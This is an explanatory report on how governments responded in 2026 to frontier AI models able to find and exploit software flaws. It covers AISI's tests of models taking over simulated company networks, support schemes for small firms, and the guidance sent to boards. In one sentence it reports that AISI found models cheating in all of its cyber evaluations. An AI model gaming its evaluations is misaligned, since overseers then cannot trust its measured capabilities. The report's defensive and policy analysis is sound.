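# National responses to AI-driven cyberattacks: security guidance, support for small firms, and budgets

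## What changed in April 2026 and why governments responded

Since April 2026 several governments have been preparing companies and public bodies for cyberattacks carried out in large part by artificial intelligence. They have written to company boards, offered money and advisers to small firms, set up offices to handle software flaws, and planned budgets and staff for 2027. The immediate cause was Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April. It could find and exploit software flaws far better than earlier models. By 15 April ministers in London had written to business leaders, and officials in Seoul had called in the security chiefs of 40 major companies.

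### How an attack uses a software flaw

Large programs contain mistakes. A mistake that an attacker can use, whether in the software or in how it was set up, is called a vulnerability, or flaw. To break in, the attacker also needs an exploit, a working method of using the flaw to gain access or cause damage. Until recently, writing one took rare skill. The software's maker can remove the flaw with an update called a patch. The patch protects an organisation only once the organisation installs it, which can mean finding every affected machine, testing the update and taking a server out of service for a night.

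The exposure window is the time between an attacker being able to use a flaw and the organisation closing it. At first the maker may not know about the flaw (a zero-day), so there is no patch and the customer can only limit the damage. Once a patch is out, the customer remains exposed until it installs the patch. Attackers can take advantage of that delay because comparing the old and new versions of a program shows them where the flaw was. AI shortens the time they need. The South Korean daily Kyunghyang Shinmun quoted Kim Seung-joo, a professor of information security at Korea University, who argued in April that firms should overhaul how they respond before anything else. He said the time between finding a flaw and attacking through it had become so short that slow decisions were now a weakness in themselves.

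Many attacks don't need an unknown flaw. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), describes one from February 2026, two months before Mythos. An attacker with little skill used several commercial AI services to run a widespread campaign with stolen passwords. The attacker exploited familiar weaknesses, getting into devices that had weak passwords and no multi-factor login.

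### The Mythos announcement and Project Glasswing

Mythos Preview is a frontier model, one of the most capable general AI models of its time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, nearly all of them without human guidance. One flaw had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for tight security and used to run firewalls, for 27 years. It let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in FFmpeg, a component that many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. In the Linux kernel, the core software of most of the world's servers, the model linked several flaws into one attack that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine.

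Anthropic attributed these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. This is difficult for governments because any company that builds a better coding model may well end up with a better hacking model too.

Anthropic decided against a general release. Instead it set up Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their own products and in open-source software before attackers had similar tools. The launch partners were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. In October it moved the project's members into a wider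 scheme with three tiers of access for security professionals.

All eleven launch partners have their headquarters in the United States, and none is a government. Access was uneven even within the US government. Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity* reported in April that the National Security Agency and the Commerce Department's AI testing institute had the model, but the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps civilian organisations defend themselves, did not. Everyone outside the project would benefit through patches, so a firm that was slow to install them would gain little.

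### What the British tests found

Anthropic had a commercial interest in how people saw its model, so governments needed an assessment from outside the company. The UK had one within days from its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for the government. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports the results of two kinds of test.

The simpler kind is a set of hacking puzzles, called capture-the-flag tasks, in which the model must break into a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level tasks, which no model had completed before April 2025. Because each puzzle tests one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes dozens of steps across many machines, AISI had also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Attacking it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance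 to complete takeover, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over the whole network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, also from Anthropic, averaged 16.

AISI qualified this result. The model started with access to the network, which had no active defenders and lacked the usual defensive software. It also faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms in a real company. AISI concluded that, once inside, Mythos Preview could attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" by itself, but AISI could not say whether the model would get through good defences. Mythos Preview also failed on a second network, Cooling Tower, which imitates industrial control equipment, though it got stuck in the ordinary office systems and never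 properly reached the industrial ones.

Some people thought the alarm was overdone. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. AISI's figures partly support this, since GPT-5.5 also took over The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. This is a fair objection to treating Mythos as unique, but it gives governments more reason for concern. A second company had reached about the same level within weeks, so one firm could no longer contain the ability by holding back its model.

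### Eight months, then under five

The most widely repeated figure was the growth rate of frontier AI capabilities. In *AI cyber threats*, their letter of 15 April, the British ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) told business leaders that these capabilities were doubling every four months, compared with every eight months previously. AISI's published estimate of the rate is slightly lower and much more specific.

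In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI defines the length of a hacking task as the time a human expert would take to complete it. It timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It then uses a model's results across all the tasks to work out the length at which the model succeeds 80% of the time, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model. AISI fits a curve through these lengths for the best models of each period. In November 2025 the curve showed the length doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 every 4.7 months.

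Small differences in doubling time produce large differences in yearly growth. The length of task that a model can finish reliably grows 2.8-fold in a year if it doubles every eight months, almost sixfold if it doubles every 4.7 months, and eightfold if it doubles every four months, the ministers' figure. Task length does not measure the number of attacks or the damage they do.

The estimate has weaknesses, most of which AISI acknowledges. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and few experts have been timed on them. Leaving out any one model gives a February figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the estimate doesn't depend on a single result. Data from METR, a research non-profit that measures software engineering in a similar way, imply 4.2 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above the February curve and solved nearly all of the longest tasks, so AISI's puzzles could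 no longer measure them properly. In July AISI added that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason for some caution about exact scores. The direction of the trend has still held. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reported around the start of December that, by AISI's estimate, the strongest models since February had improved even faster.

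### The position in December 2026

April's results are now well out of date. In May AISI reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had solved both simulated networks. On 1 December AISI published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes tests of two OpenAI models on a much harder network.

| Published | Model | Simulated network | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
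| April | Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| April | Mythos Preview | Cooling Tower | none |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

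Unlike The Last Ones, which contains flaws that AISI planted for the model to find, Zero Energy has no planted way in. It imitates a company doing sensitive research, with separate login systems for its offices, administrators and laboratory, and protective software on the machines. The models had to recover the scrambled password of the laboratory's chief administrator account without hints. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), they formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier networks. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had spent five months on the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

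This result also comes with large caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. No security team was watching, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the previous months' patches. A set-up mistake also let the models reach internal services that should have been closed to them. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, rightly stresses the difference between breaking into a network and starting inside it. Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-secured organisation. Yet he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks unaided, given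 the security that the NCSC commonly finds in them. At $168 a run, an attacker with such a model could afford to try a great many networks, even if only a few attempts succeeded.

Companies can monitor and restrict the models they host, but not open-weight models, which anyone, including attackers, can download and run. In July AISI estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. Haigh therefore expects open models to match the two Astra models during 2027. Holding a model back gives defenders some months, and how they use them depends largely on how much they are willing to spend.

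### Why firms may spend too little

When a firm decides how much to spend on security, it counts its own losses but not those of customers whose data leak or of suppliers and buyers whose work stops. Suppose £10,000 a year of extra protection would cut a firm's yearly chance of a serious breach by five percentage points, and a breach would cost the firm £100,000. The protection would save the firm £5,000 a year on average, so a sensible owner would not buy it. If the same breach would cost customers and suppliers another £200,000, the protection would be worth £15,000 a year to everyone combined, but the owner still would not buy it. Lawsuits and insurance premiums shift some of these outside losses back to the firm, but slowly, and it is often hard to trace a loss to one company's unpatched software.

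If AI doubles the number of attempted attacks, so that the same protection removes ten percentage points of risk, the firm's own saving rises to £10,000 and the purchase breaks even. Some firms will therefore spend more without government prompting, provided they know that the risk has changed, but owners who last considered it in 2025 probably do not know.

Another problem for small firms is that they employ no specialists. Defenders can also use AI to search their own code for flaws or sift network records, but somebody has to choose the tools, connect them and judge the results. The experts GAO consulted named cost and a shortage of AI skills among the obstacles.

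Shared software is another risk, because a flaw in Linux affects most of the world's servers. No single user has much reason to pay to find such a flaw when all the others would benefit for free. Glasswing's credits and donations partly fill that gap. Connected systems are vulnerable in the same way. Kyunghyang Shinmun reported worries in Seoul that a break-in at one weak point could endanger a whole payments network and, at worst, set off a bank run.

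The logic is sound, but it is harder to establish how much firms underspend, and those who complain loudest about it have a stake in the issue. In *Cyber chief* (2026), the NCSC blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. In Seoul, the call for the state to close small firms' security gap came out of meetings with the industry, including companies that sell security products.

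Governments can respond in four ways. They can tell owners that the risk has changed and what to do about it. They can subsidise protection so that it is worth buying for a firm that counts only its own losses, though some of the money will go to firms that would have bought it anyway. State-run technical services, such as the NCSC's free Early Warning alerts, can reach thousands of firms that have no specialist. Governments can also impose legal duties, which oblige firms to act even when they would not benefit financially. The UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for instance, would make operators of essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. In South Korea, the Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) and the Korea Internet and Security Agency (KISA), which carries out the ministry's programmes, handle most of this work for private firms, while the National Intelligence Service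 leads for the public sector. In the UK, the NCSC provides advice and technical services, while ministries and regulators handle funding and legal duties. In the US, CISA provides advice and services, while Congress and the regulators of each industry set the duties.

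## Government support for business cyber security before April 2026, and its uptake

The 2026 measures built on older schemes. The UK had certified firms' basic protections since 2014, South Korea paid for security checks and services at small firms, and Japan had approved low-cost monitoring for companies without security specialists. Few firms used any of these schemes. Most UK firms did not buy a certificate, although any firm could, and South Korea funded only a few hundred places a year.

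### The five controls of Cyber Essentials

Cyber Essentials, the British scheme, grew out of GCHQ's investigations of attacks on several large organisations. According to the NCSC's brochure *Cyber Essentials*, the intruders were capable but their techniques were "far from cutting edge", and at least one of five controls would have stopped each attack from going further. Officials considered adding more controls, but each would have made the scheme harder and more expensive to follow. They kept these five:

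- Firewalls block connections from the internet that the business does not need.
- Secure configuration means setting up computers so that they offer an intruder as few ways in as possible.
- Security update management means installing patches for serious flaws within 14 days of their release.
- User access control limits who can reach the firm's data and what they can do with it. It includes multi-factor login, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password.
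- Malware protection finds and disables malicious software before it does harm.

The scheme assumes an attacker who comes in from the internet with publicly known tools. The 14-day patching limit affects the exposure window most directly, but if an attacker needs two days to turn a patch into an exploit, a firm that patches on the last permitted day is still open to attack for twelve days. The NCSC's requirements for April 2026 recommend backups but do not require them, although a backup often saves a firm from ransomware, which locks up a victim's files until the victim pays.

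Cyber Essentials has two levels of certificate. For the standard one, the firm fills in a questionnaire, a board member signs it and an outside assessor marks the answers. The brochure puts the failure rate at 1.1%. According to the NCSC's page on the scheme, the price starts at £320 plus VAT and rises with the size of the organisation. A firm with a turnover below £20 million that certifies its whole organisation gets free cyber insurance, including round-the-clock help after an attack. Cyber Essentials Plus requires the same controls, but an assessor tests a sample of the firm's devices, and the price depends on the network.

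IASME, which runs the scheme for the NCSC, found that a few firms had exploited a loophole in the audit by installing missing updates only on the machines in the sample. IASME's *Important Update* (2026) says that, for assessments opened after 26 April 2026, a firm that fails the first test must take a second on a fresh random sample. If it fails again, it loses its standard certificate too. A firm now also fails automatically if it misses the 14-day limit or does not turn on multi-factor login for a cloud service that offers it. IASME had announced these changes by February, so they were not a response to Mythos.

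### How many British firms took part

In 2025, there were about three standard Cyber Essentials certificates for every 100 UK private businesses with employees. The share of these firms with a certificate is slightly lower, because some hold several. The estimate divides about 42,200 certificates, the sum of the quarterly figures in *Cyber Essentials Statistics* (2026), an analysis of government data by the security company CyberSmart, by 1.4 million businesses. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) (2026) reported a record 55,995 certificates for the year, but this total counts Plus holders twice, because a firm must hold the standard certificate before it can get Plus. The official total is equal to about 1% of the UK's 5.5 million private businesses, most of which have no employees.

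The average combines very different figures for businesses of different sizes. The last column below comes from DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), for which researchers questioned 2,112 businesses between August and December 2025. The other figures are from CyberSmart.

| Employees | Certificates per 100 firms, 2025 | Of which Plus | Firms that had heard of the scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
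| 1 to 9 | 1.3 | 0.4 | 14% |
| 10 to 49 | 6.7 | 2.0 | 25% |
| 50 to 249 | 21.8 | 8.5 | 56% |
| 250 or more | 48.0 | 23.7 | 64% |

The survey also asked firms whether they held a certificate, but those answers look less reliable. Among firms with 10 to 49 employees, the share that reported holding one rose from 5% to 12% in a year, while the number of certificates per 100 such firms rose only from 5.7 to 6.7. Some respondents were probably mistaken, and 18% of all businesses did not know whether they held this or a comparable certificate.

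A firm without a certificate may still have the protections. In the survey, 24% of businesses reported controls in all five areas, far more than had certified. Only 34% of businesses had a rule to install security updates within 14 days, compared with 73% of large businesses.

The government had paid for very little hands-on help. One programme gave small organisations in exposed fields, such as charities and law, free support to reach Cyber Essentials Plus. According to the brochure, it had reached 554 of them by 2025. In February 2026 DSIT and the NCSC began an advertising campaign aimed at small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs). SMEs could also book a free 30-minute consultation with an approved adviser.

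### South Korea's free checks and cheap services

KISA offered SMEs consulting, help with buying security products, and two services that need no specialist. My Server Caretaker remotely checks a company's servers for weak passwords, serious flaws and signs of intrusion, free of charge. The other is a cloud service that provides a firewall, malware detection and protection against floods of junk traffic for about 500,000 won a year. Ten regional centres handle much of the work. The programme was still running in August 2026. Asia Business Daily's *Gyeonggi Institute to Support 66 ICT SMEs Against Cyber Threats* reports that the centre for the province around Seoul offered that month to pay 80% of the cost, up to 4.8 million won for a package of products or 3.6 million for the cloud service.

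The best-known figure about these services comes from a 2025 Asia Business Daily article, *Free Security Solutions*, which reported that only 0.004% of Korean SMEs used them. The newspaper divided the 352 companies that had applied for My Server Caretaker in 2024 by the country's 8.04 million SMEs. The calculation is correct, but the result is a poor measure of demand because the service was full. KISA had money for only 350 inspections a year, so the share of SMEs receiving one would still have been 0.004% even if every SME had wanted one.

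The 8.04 million is also a poor base for the share, because South Korea's official SME statistics (2026) count sole proprietors, inactive firms and unregistered businesses, many of which will have no server to inspect. The share also leaves out the 607 firms on the cloud service, but adding them raises it only to about 0.01%.

The finance ministry nevertheless cited low use as its reason for cutting the budget. Funding for the cloud service fell from 10 billion won to 2.3 billion in two years. The newspaper dated these cuts to 2023–2025 in one article and 2022–2024 in another. The number of users fell from 1,237 in 2022 to 690 in 2023. In June 2025 the government let firms use the service for up to three years instead of one, but Asia Business Daily's *Security Support for SMEs Extended to 'Up to 3 Years'* estimated that the remaining money would cover only about 300 firms. Longer stays also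 leave fewer places for new firms.

More firms took part when funding increased. Lee, a reporter for the Korean outlet DigitalToday, reported in March 2026 that MSIT had spent 3.24 billion won from a supplementary budget. The ministry checked 2,242 firms for basic flaws free of charge, more than six times the yearly limit of My Server Caretaker, and gave them reports and advice on what it found. It also trained 757 people from 567 companies. A shortage of places therefore explains at least part of the low use in earlier years.

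### The Korean security plans of October 2025 and early 2026

By then a run of large breaches had moved the government's attention to big companies. Breaches hit SK Telecom in April 2025 and KT, another telecoms company, in September. In October the interior ministry admitted that hackers had got into the government's administrative network, and a breach at the online retailer Coupang followed in November. The National AI Strategy Committee's roadmap for reporting software flaws (2026) counts 2,383 reported incidents in 2025, up from 1,887 the year before.

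On 22 October 2025 several ministries published a joint plan, which the law firm Shin & Kim (2025) summarised. The government would immediately check about 1,600 systems for flaws, including 949 belonging to telecoms companies and online platforms and 261 in finance. All listed companies would have to disclose their security measures, and chief executives would be legally responsible for security. Investigators would be able to enter a company if there were signs of a hack, even if it had not reported one. The plan also promised more support centres for small firms.

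Further rules followed at the start of 2026. Another law firm, Hwawoo (2026), told clients to expect fines of up to 10% of revenue for serious incidents, and certification audits that test whether protections work in practice. The AI committee had criticised existing Korean certificates for relying largely on one-off or yearly checks. Cyber Essentials has the same weakness, since its certificate lasts a year but confirms a firm's protections only on the day of issue.

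### Japan's low-cost monitoring service

Japan's government went further towards doing the work for firms. It approves commercial services that small companies can buy under the label Cybersecurity Otasuke-tai, roughly "cybersecurity helpers". According to a leaflet from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), the services include a helpdesk, round-the-clock monitoring, emergency assistance after an attack, and simple insurance against the cost of calling out the emergency team. Customers need no technical knowledge to install or run them.

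Monitoring a network costs 10,000 yen a month and monitoring devices costs 2,000 yen, so a firm that wants both pays roughly 12,000 yen. A government subsidy of 50,000 to 1.5 million yen could cover part of the fees for up to two years. METI reports that several thousand companies have used the service, which is more than either Korean service reached but still a very small share of Japan's SMEs. The service addresses the shortage of specialists well, but its listed functions do not include installing patches, so firms must still do this themselves.

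Japan also has a much lighter scheme, Security Action, in which a firm declares that it is taking certain steps. Nobody checks these declarations, so customers have little reason to rely on them. A survey report by the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA) (2025), the public body behind the scheme, cites an earlier finding that the declaration had not won firms the customer trust they had hoped for.

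### Why small firms stayed away

Many owners had never heard of the support available. Only 1% of British businesses named the NCSC, unprompted, as a source of security advice. Park Jinwan, who leads KISA's work with SMEs, told Asia Business Daily that because the Korean services were poorly promoted, only firms with strongly committed chief executives knew of them and applied.

Many businesses that know about government guidance do not act on it. In the British survey, 58% of businesses recognised at least one government campaign or guide from a list, up from 38% a year earlier, though the list was also longer. Of those that recognised at least one, 46% had done nothing in response, up from 39% the year before.

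Most owners also have little experience of serious loss. Among British firms that had suffered a breach or attack, the median reported cost of the worst one was £0, and only one in twenty reported a cost of £4,000 or more. When losses are usually this small, even £320 can look like poor value, particularly if customers and suppliers bear part of the damage. A survey like this will largely miss the rare attack that ruins a company. The head of a small Korean manufacturer told Asia Business Daily that, until ransomware hit the company, at least ten other things, such as missing payroll, had seemed more likely to ruin it. A 2020 survey of 1,522 companies by METI's Kansai bureau (2021) found that about one in ten took no security measures. The most common reason, given by about 40% of these, was that they held no important information.

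Some of this confidence is misplaced. DSIT's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024) compared certified firms with firms that had never held a certificate. The uncertified firms were less worried about an attack (3.7 on a ten-point scale, against 5.8 for certified firms) but about equally sure that they understood security. Several certified firms said the certification process had revealed weaknesses they had not known about.

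For firms that want to improve their security, the fee is often the smallest cost. A small British health company told DSIT's interviewers that it could not afford £18,000 for new computers, and a manufacturer said that its machines ran on old software that could never pass. The head of a Korean company that sells security systems put the cost of installing one at tens of millions of won.

Discounts do not help firms that cannot tell what to buy. Small British firms told the interviewers that they left security decisions to their IT supplier, and one owner had asked their grandchildren. Several found official guidance too complicated and wanted a simple list of steps. In a Korean industry survey reported in Asia Business Daily's *The Dark Side of Digital Transformation*, the most common reason for not spending on security was not knowing what the firm needed (38.3%).

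Pressure from customers seems to work better than advice. In DSIT's evaluation, 35% of certified firms said they first got a certificate mainly because government contracts required it, the most common reason given. Private buyers had been slower to require certification. Only 3% of British businesses required Cyber Essentials from their suppliers in late 2025, though among large businesses the share had risen from 10% to 26% in a year. Buyers have good reason to require it, because an attack on a supplier can disrupt their own business. METI noted that when ransomware halted the Japanese retailer Askul in October 2025, online orders also stopped at Ryohin Keikaku, which relied on an Askul subsidiary for deliveries.

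## April to June 2026: warnings and guidance to boards and security officers

Governments began their response to Mythos with letters and meetings, which they could arrange in days and at little cost. On 14 April 2026, South Korea's science ministry (MSIT) contacted the chief information security officers of about 30,000 companies. Two British ministers published an open letter to business leaders the next day. By the end of June, the Isle of Man, Japan and the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance had also issued warnings or guidance. Most of this guidance repeated advice that many firms had long ignored, with a warning that they now had less time to follow it. South Korea's financial regulator went further and changed its rules so that banks could install patches faster and use more AI.

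### South Korea's notice and emergency meetings

The National Security Office in South Korea's presidential office had ordered ministries to prepare an emergency response across the public, private and military sectors. DigitalToday reported that the Ministry of Science and ICT, in its notice of 14 April, asked chief information security officers (CISOs) to check their companies' security urgently, watch for attacks that used AI and report any unusual ones to the Korea Internet & Security Agency. The ministry could contact them directly because Korean law requires many companies to appoint a CISO and register that person with the government.

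Only the request to report AI attacks was specific to the new threat, and it was hard to carry out. In October Choi Woo-hyuk, who heads information security policy at MSIT, told lawmakers that even experts found it very difficult to tell whether AI was behind an attack, according to the Korean daily Segye Ilbo. A login with a stolen password leaves much the same record whether a person or a program entered it. Choi said one sign of AI attacks is that they run automatically and strike many points at once within a very short time, but older automated tools can do that too.

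The meetings began the same afternoon, when Ryu Je-myeong, MSIT's second vice minister, met CISOs from the telecoms companies SK Telecom, KT and LG Uplus and from the largest online platforms. Asia Business Daily's *Amid Mythos Security Concerns* (2026) names Naver, Kakao, Coupang and the food delivery company Woowa Brothers among the platforms. On 15 April the ministry met security companies in the morning and the CISOs of 40 major companies from other industries in the afternoon.

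The security chiefs mainly wanted information. No Korean company belonged to Project Glasswing, so none could try Mythos on its own systems. According to the Korean edition of Asia Business Daily, participants wanted someone to verify what the model could do, and proposed a Korean version of Glasswing. A CISO from the telecoms industry asked the government to collect and share information, because companies had little access of their own. Choi acknowledged that some people thought Mythos was overrated and said the ministry would take a balanced view. The ministry had no access to the model either. Park Tae-hwan of the security company AhnLab advised firms to start with old systems, outdated software and old open-source components, where flaws tend to pile up.

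The Financial Services Commission (FSC), which regulates banks and insurers, also met CISOs on 15 April. An official told Kyunghyang Shinmun that the meeting was held so that companies could compare their preparations. In May, the security chiefs of the three telecoms companies formed a permanent council, the first of its kind, which would meet every month, as Jeong Yong-cheol (2026) reported in the Korean newspaper Electronic Times. The companies can use these meetings to agree whom to call and what to share in an attack, though monthly meetings won't help during an attack that lasts a few hours.

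### The Korean guide for chief executives and CISOs

At a parliamentary hearing on 28 April, Ryu promised written guidelines. MSIT distributed them two days later as "Corporate response guidelines and CEO action rules for preparing against AI-based cyberattacks", according to DigitalToday. KISA announced the guide on 7 May. Ground News' *CEOs Must Also Take Care of Security* (2026), a summary of a report in the Korean outlet Digital Daily, links the guide to a call for companies to automate their response because they could expect a large number of newly found flaws.

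The ministry had good reason to write separate rules for chief executives. A CISO can recommend taking a server out of service for an urgent patch, but somebody else often makes the decision. Kwak Min-gu (2026), a reporter for the Korean outlet iNews24, wrote in December that the CISOs of the country's four main commercial banks all ranked below the heads of IT. In three years, these CISOs had only once withheld approval or used a veto in a security decision. CISOs may settle objections before a decision becomes formal, so a single refusal is weak evidence that they lack power. The difference in rank, which remained half a year after the guide came out, is stronger evidence.

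MSIT also tried to show companies the threat they faced. Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, wrote in late April that officials had assessed recent AI models and confirmed that a user could find flaws and plan attacks by prompting alone, without advanced coding. Asia Business Daily's *'Mythos Shock' Requires National Response* quoted the post. On 8 May, Choi told reporters about a closed session that included a real attack on a consenting company. The attacker used Claude Opus 4.7, another Anthropic model, which in about ten minutes found what would take an expert days by hand, according to DigitalToday. The case shows how fast such an attack can be, but one test is little evidence of how often an attack like this would succeed elsewhere.

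By the end of May, the ministry was planning to turn its single notice into a regular channel. KISA would collect reports of flaws and patches and send them quickly to about 28,000 CISOs, the broadcaster SBS reported.

### Rule changes for Korean banks

Banks have a particular reason to patch slowly. A patch can break a payment system, and if customers cannot pay for an afternoon, the regulator may penalize the bank. Waiting another week usually does no visible harm, so a cautious manager will tend to wait, even when a break-in is a greater risk than an outage.

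In early July the FSC removed part of this deterrent. The Korean daily Financial News reported that the commission would no longer punish financial companies for minor outages caused by installing security patches. The Financial Security Institute, a body that supports the industry's defences, also gave companies a guide to threats from frontier AI to speed up their internal decisions. In April Kim Seung-joo of Korea University had said firms should fix slow decisions first, and these two measures addressed that problem more directly than any of the general letters.

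A bank cannot be sure beforehand that an outage will stay minor, especially when the patch affects its core systems. The FSC's promised exemption is therefore most useful for patches that were already fairly safe.

The second rule change lets some South Korean financial companies apply for a one-year exemption, for AI use only, from the requirement to keep their internal systems separate from the internet. The separation makes it harder for intruders to get in but also stops staff from using AI services on outside servers. On 22 May Kwon Dae-young, vice chairman of the Financial Services Commission (FSC), met financial CISOs to discuss how companies could use AI against the new threats, according to the FSC's *Vice Chairman presides over meeting on cybersecurity risks* (2026). The FSC says 49 companies are large enough to qualify for the exemption, with at least 10 trillion won in assets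 and 1,000 regular staff. Experts assess each applicant's security management and skill with AI before the FSC issues a no-action letter, a written promise not to punish the company for departing from the rule.

Limiting the exemption to large companies is reasonable because every new outside connection gives attackers a possible way in and has to be monitored. But the limit disadvantages smaller financial companies, which have fewer people to do security work by hand and cannot apply for the tools that might do some of it.

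### The British ministers' letter

The British government wrote to companies of every size. In their *Open Letter to Businesses on AI Cyber Threats* (2026), Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said that serious attacks had long depended on a small number of highly skilled criminals, and that AI could now do much of their work. They cited AISI's tests of Mythos. They added that OpenAI had expanded its own restricted programme for security work the night before, and that they expected other companies to follow. They then asked business leaders to do three things.

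Kendall and Jarvis asked boards to take charge of cyber security themselves and, if they had not discussed it recently, to do so at their next meeting and regularly after that. They recommended the Cyber Governance Code of Practice, a 2025 government document on directors' responsibilities, and the NCSC's Cyber Action Toolkit for smaller businesses. Because no company can prevent every incident, they also asked boards to plan and rehearse their response to a serious one, and to consider how insurance could help them recover. A week later the government added a short version of the advice to the letter's web page. This version recommends the code only to larger businesses, which is more realistic because a firm with five employees may never hold a board meeting.

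The ministers' letter also advised businesses to get a Cyber Essentials certificate and look to require the same controls from their suppliers. It advised large organisations to use the NCSC's Cyber Assessment Framework, a more demanding set of checks. The ministers argued that most successful attacks exploit "outdated software, weak passwords, missing backups", and recommended the certificate as protection against the most common attacks. But the certificate does not require backups, so a certified firm could still lose its files to ransomware. The ministers also wrote that certification is neither expensive nor difficult for most businesses. The fee is low, but the new equipment a firm needs in order to pass can be expensive. The request about suppliers may have the most effect, because firms tend to get certified when a customer requires it, but private buyers were free to ignore the request.

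Finally, the ministers asked organisations to follow NCSC advice and sign up for Early Warning, a free service through which the NCSC alerts them to signs of an attack on the internet addresses they register. Even a small firm needs somebody who knows what to do when an alert arrives. Regulators would give further advice to the industries they supervise.

Kendall and Jarvis offered no new money and set no deadline for firms to act. They said the steps were the same as those for ordinary cyber threats.

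### The Isle of Man, Japan and the Five Eyes

The Isle of Man, a self-governing British dependency with a large financial industry, issued its advice on 16 April. Its national Cyber Security Centre (CSC) published a two-page advisory, *Anthropic Claude Mythos Preview Statement* (2026), which told business leaders that there was no immediate threat but that they should expect companies to disclose flaws at a faster rate in the coming months. The CSC recommended seven familiar measures:

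- removing exposed systems and restricting access;
- installing patches "without delay" and speeding up the process for doing so;
- keeping an up-to-date list of hardware and software;
- monitoring devices and systems;
- preparing to limit the damage from a break-in;
- reviewing and practising plans for incidents and for keeping the business running;
- making the board responsible for cyber risk.

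None of this was new, but the CSC gave technical staff more practical advice than the British ministers did. The list of hardware and software is especially useful, because a company cannot patch a machine it has forgotten. The CSC mistakenly wrote in the advisory that nobody had yet evaluated Mythos independently, although the British ministers had cited AISI's tests the day before.

Japan acted later and addressed a narrower audience. On 18 May the National Cybersecurity Office (2026) and eight other government bodies, including the police and the financial regulator, sent a joint notice to operators of critical infrastructure. The nine bodies asked managers to take the lead in preparing for attackers who use advanced AI. They also told operators to assume that software makers would find and fix flaws faster and in much greater numbers, and encouraged them to use AI actively to defend themselves,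 for example to detect and respond to attacks.

The warning about numbers matters because each flaw that a defender finds before an attacker does still becomes another patch for every user of the software. If a hospital installs 20 patches a month and spends two hours testing and installing each one, the work takes about a quarter of one employee's time. At 80 patches a month, it would take all of that employee's time. Japan's assumption soon looked sound. Within a week of the notice, Anthropic published its first report on Glasswing, which counted more than 16,000 flaws, according to SBS.

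On 22 June the heads of the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, from the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a joint statement that attackers could be using powerful AI models within months and that the danger was greater than they had expected (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). They wrote that "cyber risk assumptions can become outdated in months, not years". Computer Weekly called the warning unprecedented and linked it to concern that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea might quickly catch up with American models.

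The statement matters to boards because many companies review their risks once a year. If the agencies are right, a company that did so in January may be relying on wrong assumptions by the summer, even if its own systems have not changed.

### How the notices compare

The table sets out what four of the notices asked for.

| Notice | Audience | Patching | AI for defence | Response and recovery | What was new |
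|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 14 April | CISOs at about 30,000 companies | Urgent security checks, no deadline reported | None reported | Tell KISA about unusual AI attacks | Reporting of AI attacks |
| UK, 15 April | All business leaders | No deadline in the letter, 14 days under Cyber Essentials | None | Rehearse a serious incident, consider insurance | No new steps |
| Isle of Man, 16 April | Business leaders and technical staff | "Without delay" | None | Review and practise incident and continuity plans | Warning of faster disclosure of flaws |
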